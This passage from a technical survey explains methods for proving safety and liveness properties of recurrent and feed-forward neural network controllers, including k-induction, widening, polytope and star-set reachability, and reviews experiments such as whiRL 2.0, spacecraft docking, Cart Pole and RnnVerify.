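k-induction can also fail for every k when a variable can be any integer. In an example from de Moura and colleagues, x starts at 0 and grows by 2 at each step, so it is always even and the claim that x is never 3 is true. But the chain -3, -1, 1, 3 breaks the inductive step for k = 3, and starting further back breaks it for any larger k. They show that k-induction is complete exactly when chains without repetitions have a maximum length. Two states can count as a repetition even if they are not equal. In timed automata,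 which are state machines with real-valued clocks, the clock values fall into finitely many regions, and values in the same region behave alike. Forbidding two visits to the same region restores completeness.

Requiring distinct states helps even less when the RNN property depends on the time step. The step number t is then part of the state, and because t always increases, no two states in a chain are equal. For a bound that grows linearly with time, the requirement therefore has no effect.

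In principle, k-induction is complete again on a computer, because a computer stores only finitely many numbers. But with 32-bit floating-point numbers, o takes about 17 million steps to go from 0 past 1 when h is just above 2^-24, so k would have to be about that large.

### When longer chains help

The network above keeps a stray hidden value forever. In other networks, whether raising k is worthwhile depends largely on what happens to such a value.

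The stray value fades if the spectral radius of H⁺ is below 1. In that case, let β solve β = H⁺β + c, where c is again the most that the inputs can add. Any list of ceilings strictly above β in every component passes the inductive step for some k, even if it fails for k = 1, because applying H⁺ k times shrinks the influence of the first state toward 0 as k grows. The template with constants can also prove ceilings for such layers, so here k-induction avoids a search but doesn't extend what one can prove.

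If the layer amplifies, the stray value grows and longer chains hardly help. The neuron with w = 1.1 and inputs in [-3, 3] satisfies m_t ≤ 5.1(t-1) up to T = 12, but the bound is not inductive. Suppose a chain begins at step 2 with a stored value of 3.5, slightly above the true maximum of 3. With inputs of 3, the stored value stays within the bound through step 11 and then reaches 56.9 at step 12, where the limit is 56.1. So every k up to 10 fails. With k = 11, the proof succeeds only because the chain starts at step 1, where the bound forces the stored value to 0, and this is no different from unrolling the network over the whole horizon.

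### Repairing the proof with an extra condition

For the network with o and h, adding the condition h ≤ 0 solves the problem. If o ≤ 1 and h ≤ 0, then the next o is at most ReLU(1) = 1 and the next h is 0, so the combined condition is inductive with k = 1.

The linear template finds that condition automatically and at once, as an upper slope of 0 for h. A method from de Moura and colleagues, which works backward from failures, does worse. When the inductive step fails, they assume that the first state of the chain is unreachable, compute all the states that could start such a chain, and exclude them from the candidate. One round of this turned a failed proof with k = 3 into a successful one in their example, a protocol that keeps two processes from using a shared resource at the same time.

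For this network with k = 1, the first round adds o + h ≤ 1, the second adds o + 2h ≤ 1, and the nth adds o + nh ≤ 1. This still allows o = 0 with h = 1/n. The conditions approach h ≤ 0 but never imply it, so the procedure does not terminate, even though the neurons' values never change.

*Boosting k‑Induction with Continuously‑Refined Invariants* states that in software verification, too, k-induction works only when auxiliary invariants strengthen its assumption. It therefore runs an invariant generator in parallel with k-induction and gradually makes the generator more precise. For an RNN, the template search could serve as the generator. It would bound individual neurons to keep stray values small, and the longer chain would supply the relations between neurons that the template can't express.

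### whiRL 2.0: two searches in alternation

Neural network verification took up k-induction for controllers. Amir and colleagues, whose tool whiRL 2.0 appeared earlier for its binary search, alternate two queries for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

1. Search for a violation within k steps of a starting state. This is bounded model checking, and a SAT answer refutes the property.
2. If there is none, run the k-induction query, which may begin in any state. An UNSAT answer proves the property.
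3. If neither query settles the matter, increase k by 1 and repeat until the time limit.

The predecessor, whiRL 1.0, only searched for violations. It could refute a property but prove one only under very strong assumptions, such as every run ending within a few steps.

The second query also handles liveness. A state is good if it shows the desired behavior. The solver looks for k consecutive states, none of which is good. If the result is UNSAT, every stretch of k consecutive states contains a good one, so no run can avoid good states forever. The proof needs no separate base case because the query allows the stretch to begin anywhere.

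An UNSAT answer therefore proves more than liveness, since it gives a deadline of k steps. But the method can't prove a liveness property that has no single deadline for all starting values. For example, if a neuron halves its value at each step, the value eventually falls to 0.01 or below from every start, but larger starting values take longer, so no k gives a proof. If we also require h ≤ 6, ten halvings bring the value down to about 0.006 or less, and k = 11 gives a proof. Liveness proofs, too, can therefore need a bound from another method.

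### Aurora and Pensieve

Two of the tool's three case studies, Aurora and Pensieve, used k-induction. Aurora, the data-rate controller from the previous section, takes 30 inputs, three statistics for each of the last ten steps, and has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs. Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next chunk of a streamed video.

| Controller | Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | If network conditions stay excellent, it eventually raises the rate | 2 | a few seconds |
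| Aurora | If network conditions stay poor, it eventually lowers the rate | 5 | about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | If conditions are poor, it lowers the resolution before the download ends | 1 | about 20 minutes |

Both Aurora results hold for infinite runs. Under excellent conditions, at least one of any two consecutive decisions raises the rate, and under poor conditions, at least one of any five consecutive decisions lowers it. The first result is compatible with the earlier finding that a single decision sometimes cuts the rate under excellent conditions, because the next decision must then raise it.

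The times suggest that verification can slow down sharply as the chain gets longer. Two copies of Aurora's network have 96 hidden ReLUs and five copies have 240, which is 2.5 times as many, but the time rose from seconds to hours. The two properties differ, though, so chain length may not explain all of the increase.

Pensieve's property is a safety property because every download ends. whiRL 1.0 had neither proved nor refuted it. The proof assumes that each chunk holds four seconds of video and takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download, so buffered video never accumulates. The proof used k = 1, which is ordinary induction.

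### Why a window of observations suits the method

Both controllers are feed-forward networks rather than RNNs, and they use a window of recent observations as memory. This kind of memory has three advantages for k-induction.

Two consecutive input windows of Aurora share nine of their ten observations, and enforcing this overlap makes the chain smaller. Five separate copies of the network would have 150 free inputs, but with the overlap enforced they have only 42, three for each of the 14 distinct observations. Amir and colleagues add the overlap constraints explicitly to reduce the search.

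After ten steps, Aurora's window also contains nothing from the first window, so a strange first state can no longer influence the chain. In an RNN, however, a stray hidden value can persist for any number of steps, as h did in the small network above.

Using a window of observations as the state also largely removes the question of which states are reachable. Any sequence of observations that the environment can produce is a possible window, whereas many combinations of hidden values never occur in any run. Aurora is a congestion controller and should recover from any situation, so Amir and colleagues count every state as a starting state, which makes every state reachable.

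The results for Aurora and Pensieve are therefore good evidence that k-induction works for networks that act repeatedly, but much weaker evidence that it works for networks with a hidden state, where the obstacles described above remain.

### Docking a spacecraft

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) applies a related idea to a simulated spacecraft that should dock with another one. The controller reads the spacecraft's position (x, y) and its velocity in both directions and chooses the thrust. The spacecraft should eventually enter a square with 0.7-meter sides around its target, which is a liveness property.

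A standard way to prove such a property is to find a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and can't fall forever. The obvious choice is the distance to the target. Mandal and colleagues measure it as |x| + |y|, which a verifier for ReLU networks can handle, unlike the straight-line distance. But the spacecraft sometimes has to move away from the target before it can turn around, so the distance doesn't always fall. They therefore require only that, after k steps, either the distance or the speed, measured in the same way, has dropped by more than some ε > 0.

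If this holds in every state, the spacecraft eventually moves closer. Otherwise, its speed would keep dropping by more than ε until it became negative, which is impossible.

In each direction, the checks covered positions up to 25 meters from the target and velocities up to 0.2. A single query over this region would have been too hard, so the region was split into 25 subregions, and a subregion was divided further whenever its query ran out of time. The requirement was proved in all 71 of the final subregions.

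| | Smallest | Median | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Time in seconds | 0.02 | 1.76 | 194 | 4,296 |

Based on the average, the computation took just under four hours in total, most of it on a few hard subregions. Subregions near the target were harder than distant ones.

This success depended on changing the controller. The original network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a meter from its target, drifted steadily away, and turned around only after many steps. The new controller has two layers of 20 neurons, and its training rewarded reducing the distance that the proof uses. The spacecraft now flies more directly, so a smaller k is enough.

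The result does not prove that the spacecraft docks. The spacecraft could approach while speeding up, retreat while slowing down, and repeat this forever without violating the requirement. Mandal and colleagues note that they have not proved that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it has started to, and leave this to future work. The argument also needs the requirement to hold in every state the spacecraft passes through, so the spacecraft would have to stay inside the region checked. On the same docking problem, the Lyapunov barrier certificates mentioned earlier proved both safety and liveness.

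The method called k-induction in the study differs from the definition above. It starts from one arbitrary state and compares it with the state k steps later, instead of assuming a property for k steps and proving it for the next. Both approaches use a chain of k network copies and an arbitrary starting point, and in both, a proof that fails with a smaller k can succeed with a larger one.

### Reinfier and a trap in liveness proofs

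*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a tool that implements the textbook form of k-induction for controllers. The user writes the property in a small Python-like language, and the tool passes queries to an existing verifier such as Marabou. The base case is a bounded search to depth k. For the inductive step, Reinfier builds k+1 copies of the network, links them by the environment's rules, assumes that the first k actions meet the requirement, and checks whether the last one must meet it too. It needs the extra copy because the requirement concerns the network's action in every state, including the final one.

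Its liveness formula resembles the one in whiRL 2.0 but adds that all states in the chain must differ. This addition is harmless for safety properties, but it can make the formula hold even when liveness is violated. For example, a controller that gets stuck in a single bad state forever violates liveness, yet the formula holds for k = 2 because no chain of two different bad states exists. A run that cycles among several bad states also goes undetected once k exceeds the length of the loop.

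The formula is therefore safe only alongside a separate search for loops of bad states, which Yang and colleagues describe as optional. whiRL 2.0's query doesn't have this problem because it allows repeated states, so it returns SAT for every k if the controller can get stuck.

### Has anyone applied it to true hidden states?

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to apply k-induction to the hidden state of a trained RNN, though one may exist under another name, such as "temporal induction".

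Among the nearest RNN methods, the proofs of Jacoby and colleagues are the case k = 1 and those of Lin and Hong cover only a fixed length, so neither uses k-induction with k > 1. The next section describes a forward-image test that resembles k-induction but works with whole sets of states.

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the same impression, listing recurrent controllers among the open challenges. The earlier work it cites either replaces the RNN with a finite-state model or computes reachable states under known environment dynamics. The survey identifies the main difficulty as excluding spurious hidden states, which no real history produces.

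k-induction offers a partial answer to exactly this difficulty, since it demands a history of k-1 steps where an exact answer would demand a complete one. In the two-neuron example, one step of history was enough to exclude every harmful state. How often that happens in trained networks is unknown.

The closest precedent comes from biological models. *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq* (Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits of a few spiking neurons. Each neuron carries a potential from one step to the next, which is a hidden state in the sense used here. At each step, the neuron multiplies the old potential by a leak factor between 0 and 1 and adds the weighted inputs, starting afresh after firing. Earlier work had checked such circuits automatically with Kind 2, a model checker whose methods include k-induction, so some of those proofs may have used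 it. But researchers designed these circuits by hand, and the proofs covered given ranges of parameters. Bahrami and colleagues instead used ordinary induction in Rocq, a program for writing computer-checked proofs, to cover input sequences of any length.

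## Invariant sets computed by iteration

The methods described so far begin with a guess, such as a slope, a ceiling or the property itself. Another approach computes the invariant from the network. It collects the states that the network can reach in one step, adds those it can reach in two, and continues until a further step adds no new states. No step can then leave the collected set, so the set is an inductive invariant. It is also the smallest one, because every inductive invariant contains all the reachable states.

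### A set that never stops growing

The earlier neuron that keeps half of its old value shows how this can go wrong:

h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t), with -3 ≤ x_t ≤ 3.

The neuron starts at 0, and after one step it can hold any value from 0 to 3. If the reachable values run from 0 to u, then after one more step they run from 0 to 0.5u + 3.

| Steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
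| Largest reachable value | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 5.625 | 5.994 |

After t steps the largest value is 6(1 - 0.5^t), which approaches 6 without reaching it. Every round adds new values, so the iteration never stops, even though the range from 0 to 6 is an invariant.

The remedy is to jump to a larger range and run the step check on it. Any ceiling of 6 or more passes. For example, a jump from 5.25 to 10 works because one step from a value of at most 10 gives at most 8. A jump to 5.75 fails the check, as a bad guessed slope would, because one step can then give 5.875, which is above the ceiling.

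Program analysts call a rule for such jumps a widening operator. According to *Applications of Polyhedral Computations to the Analysis and Verification*, iteration with widening always ends after finitely many rounds at a set that no step leaves, provided that enlarging a set of states never shrinks its set of successors. How tight that set is depends heavily on the operator. *A minimalistic look at widening operators* (2009) describes the simplest one for intervals, which discards any bound that is still changing. For this neuron, it removes the upper bound and leaves only h ≥ 0. Another operator instead moves the bound to the next threshold in a list. With thresholds of 1, 10 and 100, the upper bound stops at 10.

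The analyst can then tighten the result by applying the step again, which is called narrowing. This lowers the ceiling from 10 to 8, then 7, then 6.5. Each ceiling gives a valid proof, because applying the step to an invariant range gives another invariant range. Narrowing can't recover a ceiling that widening has removed, because half of infinity plus 3 is still infinity.

A poorly chosen list of thresholds can miss the answer. If the neuron kept 99% of its old value at each step instead of half, its values would approach 300, but the exact iteration would reach only about 190 after 100 steps. If it kept all of its old value, no finite threshold would bound its values, and the proof would need a bound that grows with time.

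*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) presents Craft, a tool for analyzing iterations already known to converge. Craft encloses only the final states, not the intermediate ones, which suits networks that define their output as the end point of such an iteration. An RNN that reads a new input at every step generally has no such end point, so its invariant has to cover the intermediate states too.

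### Polytopes for a decision-making task

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, 2020) computes invariant sets for a kind of RNN that neuroscientists use to model decision-making. In the random dot motion task, a person or animal watches randomly moving dots that drift slightly left or right overall, then reports the direction of the drift. The network has seven hidden neurons and runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of noisy evidence and 50 of response. The sign of the evidence determines which direction it favors. The network has made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most -0.5.

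The experiments covered two properties:

- **Consistent evidence.** If all 50 pieces of evidence lie in a given range on one side of zero, the network chooses that side.
- **One contrary spike.** If a single piece of evidence points the other way, the choice stays the same.

The second property is relevant to a dispute in neuroscience. In classical theories, subjects add up evidence over time, but in some newer accounts, one moment of strong evidence can trigger a decision.

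The choice of abstract domain, the kind of set a method can store, affects both precision and computing time. Zhang and colleagues store finite unions of convex polytopes, regions with flat faces. Unlike intervals, polytopes can relate neurons to each other, and they represent one step of a ReLU network exactly. A solver lists the combinations of ReLU modes that can occur, and the method splits the polytope into one piece for each combination and applies the corresponding linear map to each piece. In their two-neuron example, three of the four combinations are possible, so one polytope becomes three. If every piece split into three at each step, there would be 59,049 pieces after ten steps.

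Invariants avoid much of this growth. Zhang and colleagues take one polytope P, compute its image Q after one step, and stop if Q lies inside P. Otherwise they enlarge P to include Q and repeat. If the enlarged polytope becomes unsafe, they restart from the exact image of the original polytope.

They considered three ways to enlarge P. Standard widening guarantees that the iteration stops, but each use removes a constraint or raises the polytope's dimension, which can make the polytope far too large. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both P and Q, is tight but takes more computation, and the iteration may never stop. The third option, which they chose, keeps the faces of P and pushes each one outward just far enough to include Q. It is simple to compute but doesn't guarantee that the iteration stops either. On the neuron that keeps half of its value, it reproduces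 the sequence 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on.

Rounding can make such a sequence appear to end. A containment test that ignores differences below 10^-8 would accept the sequence after 29 steps, with a ceiling slightly below 6 that the next step exceeds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to numerical errors in the underlying tools but believe these errors are insignificant. A final step check with a small safety margin would remove this doubt.

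Each invariant holds for only one phase of the task, because the inputs change between phases. The method checks whether an invariant for the evidence phase is safe by propagating interval bounds through the response phase. Such an invariant would also cover a longer evidence phase, but Zhang and colleagues use it only to skip the remaining steps of a fixed 110-step trial.

### How often the polytope invariants worked

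For the first property, Zhang and colleagues tested 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes each on one processor thread. They compared three versions of their own method with two versions of the reachability tool NNV, which stores star sets (described in the next section). Their refinement version merges related polytopes once there are more than 50, and goes back to the exact polytopes wherever the merged set is too coarse to settle the property. Intervals alone could settle 19 of the 30 ranges, which are labeled "easy" in the table.

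| Method | Easy ranges solved (of 19) | Hard positive ranges solved (of 8) | Average time on these, seconds | Hard negative ranges solved (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact polytopes | 19 | 4 | 3,105 | 0 |
| Polytopes with refinement | 19 | 7 | 2,217 | 0 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 1,134 | 0 |
| NNV, exact | 16 | 0 | 6,000 | 3 |
| NNV, approximate | 19 | 3 | 449 | 3 |

The averages count a timeout as 6,000 seconds. Approximate NNV has the lowest average on the hard positive ranges partly because it finished quickly without an answer on five of them. The property was false in three of the 30 ranges, all around 0.001, the weakest positive evidence tried.

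Invariants solved 27 ranges, the most of any method. On the hard positive ranges, the main obstacle was the number of polytopes, and invariants help because a safe polytope doesn't have to be followed any further. On the hard negative ranges, single polytopes became too complicated, with about 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps, and invariants don't help with that. NNV solved all three of these ranges in about half a second each because star sets don't list the faces. But NNV has to convert its sets back to polytopes to test whether one contains another, and every invariant proof needs that test.

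Contrary spikes were harder. With the spike at one of the first four evidence steps, invariants solved 23 of 48 cases and exact NNV solved 29. The solved cases took an average of 804 seconds with invariants and 30 seconds with exact NNV. Combining invariants with refinement often worsened performance because the search for an invariant then began from a larger set and was more likely to become unsafe.

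Zhang and colleagues also tried Spacer, a model checker that, like IC3, works backward from a violation and blocks whole regions of states. It solved variants of the first property but took more than 20 hours, mainly because it computes with exact fractions that grow very long. This is a rare case of an IC3-style method running on the hidden state of a trained RNN.

### Closing a set around a controller

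For a recurrent controller, the invariant set must consist of pairs of an environment state and a hidden state. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) gives an early algorithm for proving that such a system always stays in a region C. The algorithm first computes a set containing every action the controller could take after any sequence of observations from C. A MILP then checks whether any of these actions, taken in any state of C, leads out of C. If none does, the system stays in C forever.

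This check is sound but can fail on simple systems, because it ignores which states the controller takes each action in. For example, it fails on the earlier counter, which the controller resets at 3. The set of actions contains both adding 1 and resetting, so the check also includes adding 1 at 3. Hosseini and Lomuscio reported no experiments with the algorithm.

Its successor, by Hosseini and colleagues, keeps states and actions together. To prove that φ always holds, it computes two sequences of sets. I_t contains the pairs that the system can reach in exactly t steps from its initial states. M_t contains the pairs that it can reach in t steps from anywhere, including states that never occur in a real run. For t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the algorithm does the following:

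1. If some pair in I_t violates φ, it answers "false".
2. Otherwise, if every pair in M_(t-1) satisfies φ, it answers "true".
3. Otherwise, if I_t contains nothing outside I_0, ..., I_(t-1), it answers "true".
4. If none of these applies, it moves on to the next t, and at the depth limit it answers "unknown".

Line 3 grows a set from the initial states and tests whether it has closed, meaning that another step adds no new states. Line 2 is a forward-image test. It is sound because line 1 has already checked the steps before t-1, and every state of a run from step t-1 onward lies t-1 steps after some earlier state and so belongs to M_(t-1). The printed algorithm does not check that the initial states satisfy φ, so a user should add that check.

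The algorithm can use exact sets from a MILP or larger sets from interval bounds. With the larger sets, a violation in I_t may involve states that the system cannot reach, so line 1 must return "unknown". Neither version uses widening, so line 3 never succeeds on the neuron that keeps half its value.

### Starting from every state

The forward-image test can succeed on that neuron because its upper bounds approach the limit from above. Suppose hidden values can be anything from 0 to 100 and the claim is h ≤ 8. The upper bounds of M_0 through M_6 are 100, 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.875, 8.94 and 7.47. The neuron is therefore below 8 after six steps from any starting value, which proves the claim for all lengths. The set only has to fit inside the property, even if it is still shrinking. The test would still fail at every depth for a claim with no slack, such as h ≤ 6.

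The forward-image test resembles k-induction but doesn't assume that the property φ held at the earlier steps. If every state k steps after an arbitrary start satisfies φ, the inductive step of k-induction also passes for that k. The converse fails for some of the earlier networks.

| Network and claim | Growing from the initial states | Forward-image test | k-induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that keeps half its value, h ≤ 8 | Never closes | 6 steps | k = 1 |
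| Neurons A and B, B ≤ 15 | Never closes | 2 steps | k = 2 |
| a' = ReLU(2b), b' = ReLU(a/2), a ≤ 2 | 1 step | Fails at every depth | k = 2 |
| o' = ReLU(o + h), h' = ReLU(h), o ≤ 1 | 1 step | Fails at every depth | Fails for every k |

For A and B, the two-step k-induction argument used only the fact that both neurons start from non-negative values, not the assumption B ≤ 15, so the forward-image test also passes. The third network's state always depends on its first state, so starting the iteration from all states doesn't help, and the proof depends on the assumption a ≤ 2. In the fourth network, the unreachable positive h that makes k-induction fail also makes the forward-image test fail. Growing the set from the initial states succeeds immediately, because the network starts at 0 and stays there.

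The two tests in Hosseini and colleagues' algorithm therefore complement each other. Growing a set suits systems that soon return to earlier states, while the forward-image test suits those in which the influence of past states fades.

### Which Cart Pole controllers passed?

Hosseini and colleagues tried the algorithm on Cart Pole, a standard simulation in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The cart starts at the center with the pole upright. The pole's angle must never exceed a limit, and the cart must stay within 1 unit of the center. They trained three recurrent controllers and limited the algorithm to a search depth of 9 and a running time of 10,000 seconds. Each cell below gives the result, the time in seconds and the depth at which the algorithm stopped.

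| Controller | Limit 4.5° | Limit 6° | Limit 9° | Limit 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 | Refuted, 2.7, depth 2 | Refuted, 2.3, depth 1 | Refuted, 2.0, depth 1 | Refuted, 2.3, depth 1 |
| One layer of 32 | Proved, 41.3, depth 3 | Open, timeout, depth 9 | Refuted, 7,571, depth 8 | Open, timeout, depth 9 |
| Two layers of 16 | Proved, 9.8, depth 1 | Proved, 5.3, depth 1 | Proved, 9.3, depth 1 | Proved, 11.7, depth 2 |

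The algorithm proved the requirement for the two-layer controller at every limit and refuted it for the 16-neuron controller at every limit. The forward-image test gave the three proofs at depth 1, and the growing set gave the other two. The entry for the 32-neuron controller at 9° has no invariant and a depth below the maximum of 9, which happens only when the algorithm finds a violation.

These results conflict if only the angle limit changes between columns. A pole that always stays within 4.5° also stays within 9°, so the 32-neuron controller can't both meet the first limit and violate the third. Its proof at 4.5° would also settle the two open cases.

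The three proofs at depth 1 are also puzzling. At that depth the forward-image test examines M_0, the entire state space, which includes states with the cart 4.8 units from the center that violate the requirement. Separate settings for each column, or a smaller state space than the one described, might explain the conflicts. The individual verdicts need rechecking before anyone relies on them.

Even a correct proof would be about a simplified model of the cart. The equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, which Hosseini and colleagues replaced with piecewise-linear approximations so that a MILP could represent them. The proof holds for the original simulation only if the analysis also accounts for the approximation error.

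### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

Both tests need a compact way to store sets that ReLUs have split into many pieces. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses hybrid zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is the set of points reached by adding fixed vectors to a center, with each vector multiplied by any number between -1 and 1. A hybrid zonotope adds vectors whose multiplier must be exactly -1 or 1, and linear equations that link the multipliers. Each such two-way choice can record the mode of one ReLU, so a single hybrid zonotope can represent exponentially many polytopes.

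Zhang and Xu study systems with no outside input. One RNN models the physical system, another controls it, and their combined output at each step becomes the next input. For each step t, the method computes the set of all pairs (x_1, x_t) of an initial state and the state it leads to at step t. Restricting x_1 to the permitted initial states gives the forward reachable set at step t, and restricting x_t to an unsafe region gives the initial states that reach that region at step t.

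The sets are exact, and the method never builds an unrolled network, but the descriptions of the sets grow with time. Each ReLU whose input can be either positive or negative adds four continuous multipliers, one two-way choice and three equations, and these accumulate from step to step. To limit the growth, a user can cap the number of two-way choices, and the method then replaces some ReLUs with triangles that enclose their graphs. If a ReLU's input lies between α < 0 and β > 0, its triangle has area -αβ/2. The method keeps the ReLUs with the largest triangles exact. A lower cap gives larger sets, which are still safe to use in a proof.

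Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. An RNN with 4 hidden units models the carts, and one with 8 hidden units imitates an existing controller. They computed forward sets up to step 5. Only nine ReLUs needed a two-way choice there, so a cap of nine gave exact sets, while a cap of two gave looser ones. Working backward from a small unsafe region, they found the initial states that reach it at step 5 and the full sequences of states in between. With one state every 0.1 seconds, the example covers 0.4 seconds of motion.

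The paper's safety result covers only T steps. If none of the forward sets for steps 2 to T intersects the unsafe region, the system is safe through step T. With exact sets the converse also holds, so the method decides whether the system is safe up to that step. It does not prove safety for all lengths, because it never checks whether further steps would add new states.

Adding such a test would require keeping the hidden state in the sets. Suppose a hidden neuron c starts at 0 and grows by 1 per step, and the output is ReLU(c - 10). The output is 0 for the first ten steps, so its reachable set appears to have closed by step 2, yet the output reaches 1 at step 11. The pairs (x_1, x_t) have the same problem because they omit the hidden values that also determine the next step. Zhang and Xu's algorithm computes sets of hidden values along the way, so an extension could include them.

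Backward iteration that includes the hidden state can also prove properties for all sequence lengths, sometimes without widening. If the unsafe region for the neuron that keeps half of its value is h ≥ 6, only values of at least 6 can lead to it in one step, so the backward set stops growing after one round. This set excludes the starting value of 0, which proves h < 6 at every length, a tighter upper bound than any found by widening. If the unsafe region is h ≥ 5, the backward sets start at 4, then at 2, and then include 0. The property h < 5 is therefore false, and three inputs of 3 violate it.

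## What the experiments show

Jacoby and colleagues were the first to test linear-in-time bounds on trained networks. Their tool, RnnVerify, finds the slopes with the MILP search described earlier and uses Marabou as its verifier.

### The speaker-recognition benchmark

The experiments used six networks trained to recognize speakers from VCTK, a collection of English speech. Each network takes 40 inputs per time step and has one or two recurrent layers, then five memoryless layers of 32 neurons each, then 20 outputs, one per speaker. Only 2 to 8 of its roughly 220 neurons are recurrent. The name N4,2 means four neurons in the first recurrent layer and two in the second, and N4,0 has no second recurrent layer.

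The test inputs were 25 randomly generated vectors, each repeated at every step. For each vector and each horizon T from 2 to 20, a query tested whether changing every input by up to 0.01 at every step could make the runner-up speaker's score equal or exceed the top speaker's at step T. Six networks, 25 vectors and 19 horizons give 2,850 queries.

This property is weaker than full robustness. An UNSAT answer shows that the runner-up can't overtake the top speaker, but any of the other 18 speakers still might.

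RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the queries (67%) and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the average 48.67, because a few queries took very long, the slowest 5,701 seconds. Step checks took 85% of the running time, so Jacoby and colleagues expect the method to scale better as feed-forward verifiers improve. Faster verifiers would shorten the runs but probably not settle many of the 931 undecided queries, since the tool finished every query and did not find tight enough bounds for these.

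The experiments compared RnnVerify with RNSVerify, which uses unrolling, on a smaller network that RNSVerify could handle. Both tools answered UNSAT on every query in this comparison. RnnVerify also settled another query, with T = 180, in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify ran on it for 24 hours without an answer.

The snapshot network doesn't grow with T, but the running time sometimes does. On N2,0 the average time roughly doubled between T = 3 and T = 20, from 4.0 to 8.6 seconds. On N4,0 it rose from 17 seconds at T = 3 to 481 at T = 18. This is probably because a longer horizon allows larger stored values, so the verifier has to try both modes of more ReLUs.

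### Coupled neurons and sequence length

The overall figure is 67%, but the results differ greatly between the networks. The table shows how many of the 25 vectors RnnVerify proved at four of the horizons, and the total over all 19 horizons. A recurrent weight is an entry of the matrix H, so a layer of n neurons has n² of them.

| Network | Recurrent weights | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | Total of 475 |
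|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2,0 | 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 (100%) |
| N2,2 | 8 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 (100%) |
| N4,0 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 (71%) |
| N4,2 | 20 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 329 (69%) |
| N4,4 | 32 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 (51%) |
| N8,0 | 64 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 (13%) |

RnnVerify's success never rises as the number of recurrent weights increases. The number of recurrent neurons predicts success less well. N4,4 and N8,0 both have eight recurrent neurons, but RnnVerify proved almost four times as many queries on N4,4, where each neuron has recurrent connections only to the four in its own layer. N2,2 and N4,0 both have four recurrent neurons, and RnnVerify again did better on the network with smaller layers, N2,2. Some of these differences could be due to chance, because only one network of each size was trained.

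Across all six networks, the number of proofs falls from 150 at sequence length T = 2 to 90 at T = 10, then drops only slightly, to 87, at T = 20.

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the losses to the bounds loosening over time, which is surely part of the explanation. Steady loosening alone should make the number of proofs keep falling, but the number drops suddenly and then levels off. On N4,4 it falls from 25 at T = 6 to 9 at T = 7, then stays at 8 or 9 up to T = 20, although the same slopes would allow stored values three times as large by then. On N8,0 it falls from 25 at T = 2 to 5 at T = 3, and is 2 from T = 4 onward.

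For the networks with a single recurrent layer, the earlier condition on slopes suggests another cause. With lower bounds of 0, suitable slopes exist whenever the spectral radius of H⁺ is below (T-1)/(T-2). This limit is 2 at T = 3, 1.5 at T = 4 and 1.125 at T = 10. If the radius is above the limit and the input can raise every neuron, no slopes pass the step check. That would produce a sudden drop. It would also explain why large layers do badly, since H⁺ keeps only the positive weights, and a neuron with more neighbors has more of them to add up. The few vectors that still pass may be ones that keep most hidden neurons at 0, where a slope of 0 is enough.

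This is only a conjecture. The paper gives no spectral radii, and it says the linear invariants for the undecided queries were too weak for the property check, which fits loose slopes better than a lack of valid slopes. The networks are public, so computing the radii would be a quick test. The results would also show which remedy to try, since constant upper bounds can replace loose linear ones but generally fail when the radius is above 1.

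### Star sets on the same queries

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) applies a different method to the same networks, vectors and horizons. The method computes the reachable hidden states one step at a time and stores them as star sets. A star set contains every point that equals a fixed center plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors, where the weights satisfy a list of linear constraints.

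The toy network shows how a star set develops. If every input is within 0.01 of 1, then

h_1 = 1 + 0.01a_1 and h_2 = 2 + 0.01a_1 + 0.01a_2,

with a_1 and a_2 between -1 and 1. Each new input brings a new weight. In a larger layer, several neurons can depend on the same a_1, so the set records which combinations of hidden values can occur together. Separate bounds on each neuron lose this information.

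If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the exact version of the method splits the star in two. With n hidden neurons, there can be 2^(nT) stars after T steps. The approximate version keeps a single star by enclosing the ReLU's graph in a triangle, which adds one weight and three constraints. Placing the triangle requires the range of the ReLU's input, which the method can either compute with linear programs or estimate quickly. Using only estimates is called full relaxation.

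The next table compares RnnVerify with the approximate version without relaxation on the four larger networks. The proof counts cover all horizons from 2 to 20, and the times are averages at T = 20. The RnnVerify results come from a rerun by Tran and colleagues, so they differ slightly from the original figures.

| Network | RnnVerify, proved of 475 | Star sets, proved of 475 | RnnVerify, seconds | Star sets, seconds |
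|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,0 | 337 | 466 | 151 | 0.14 |
| N4,2 | 330 | 374 | 14 | 14 |
| N4,4 | 237 | 462 | 2.6 | 509 |
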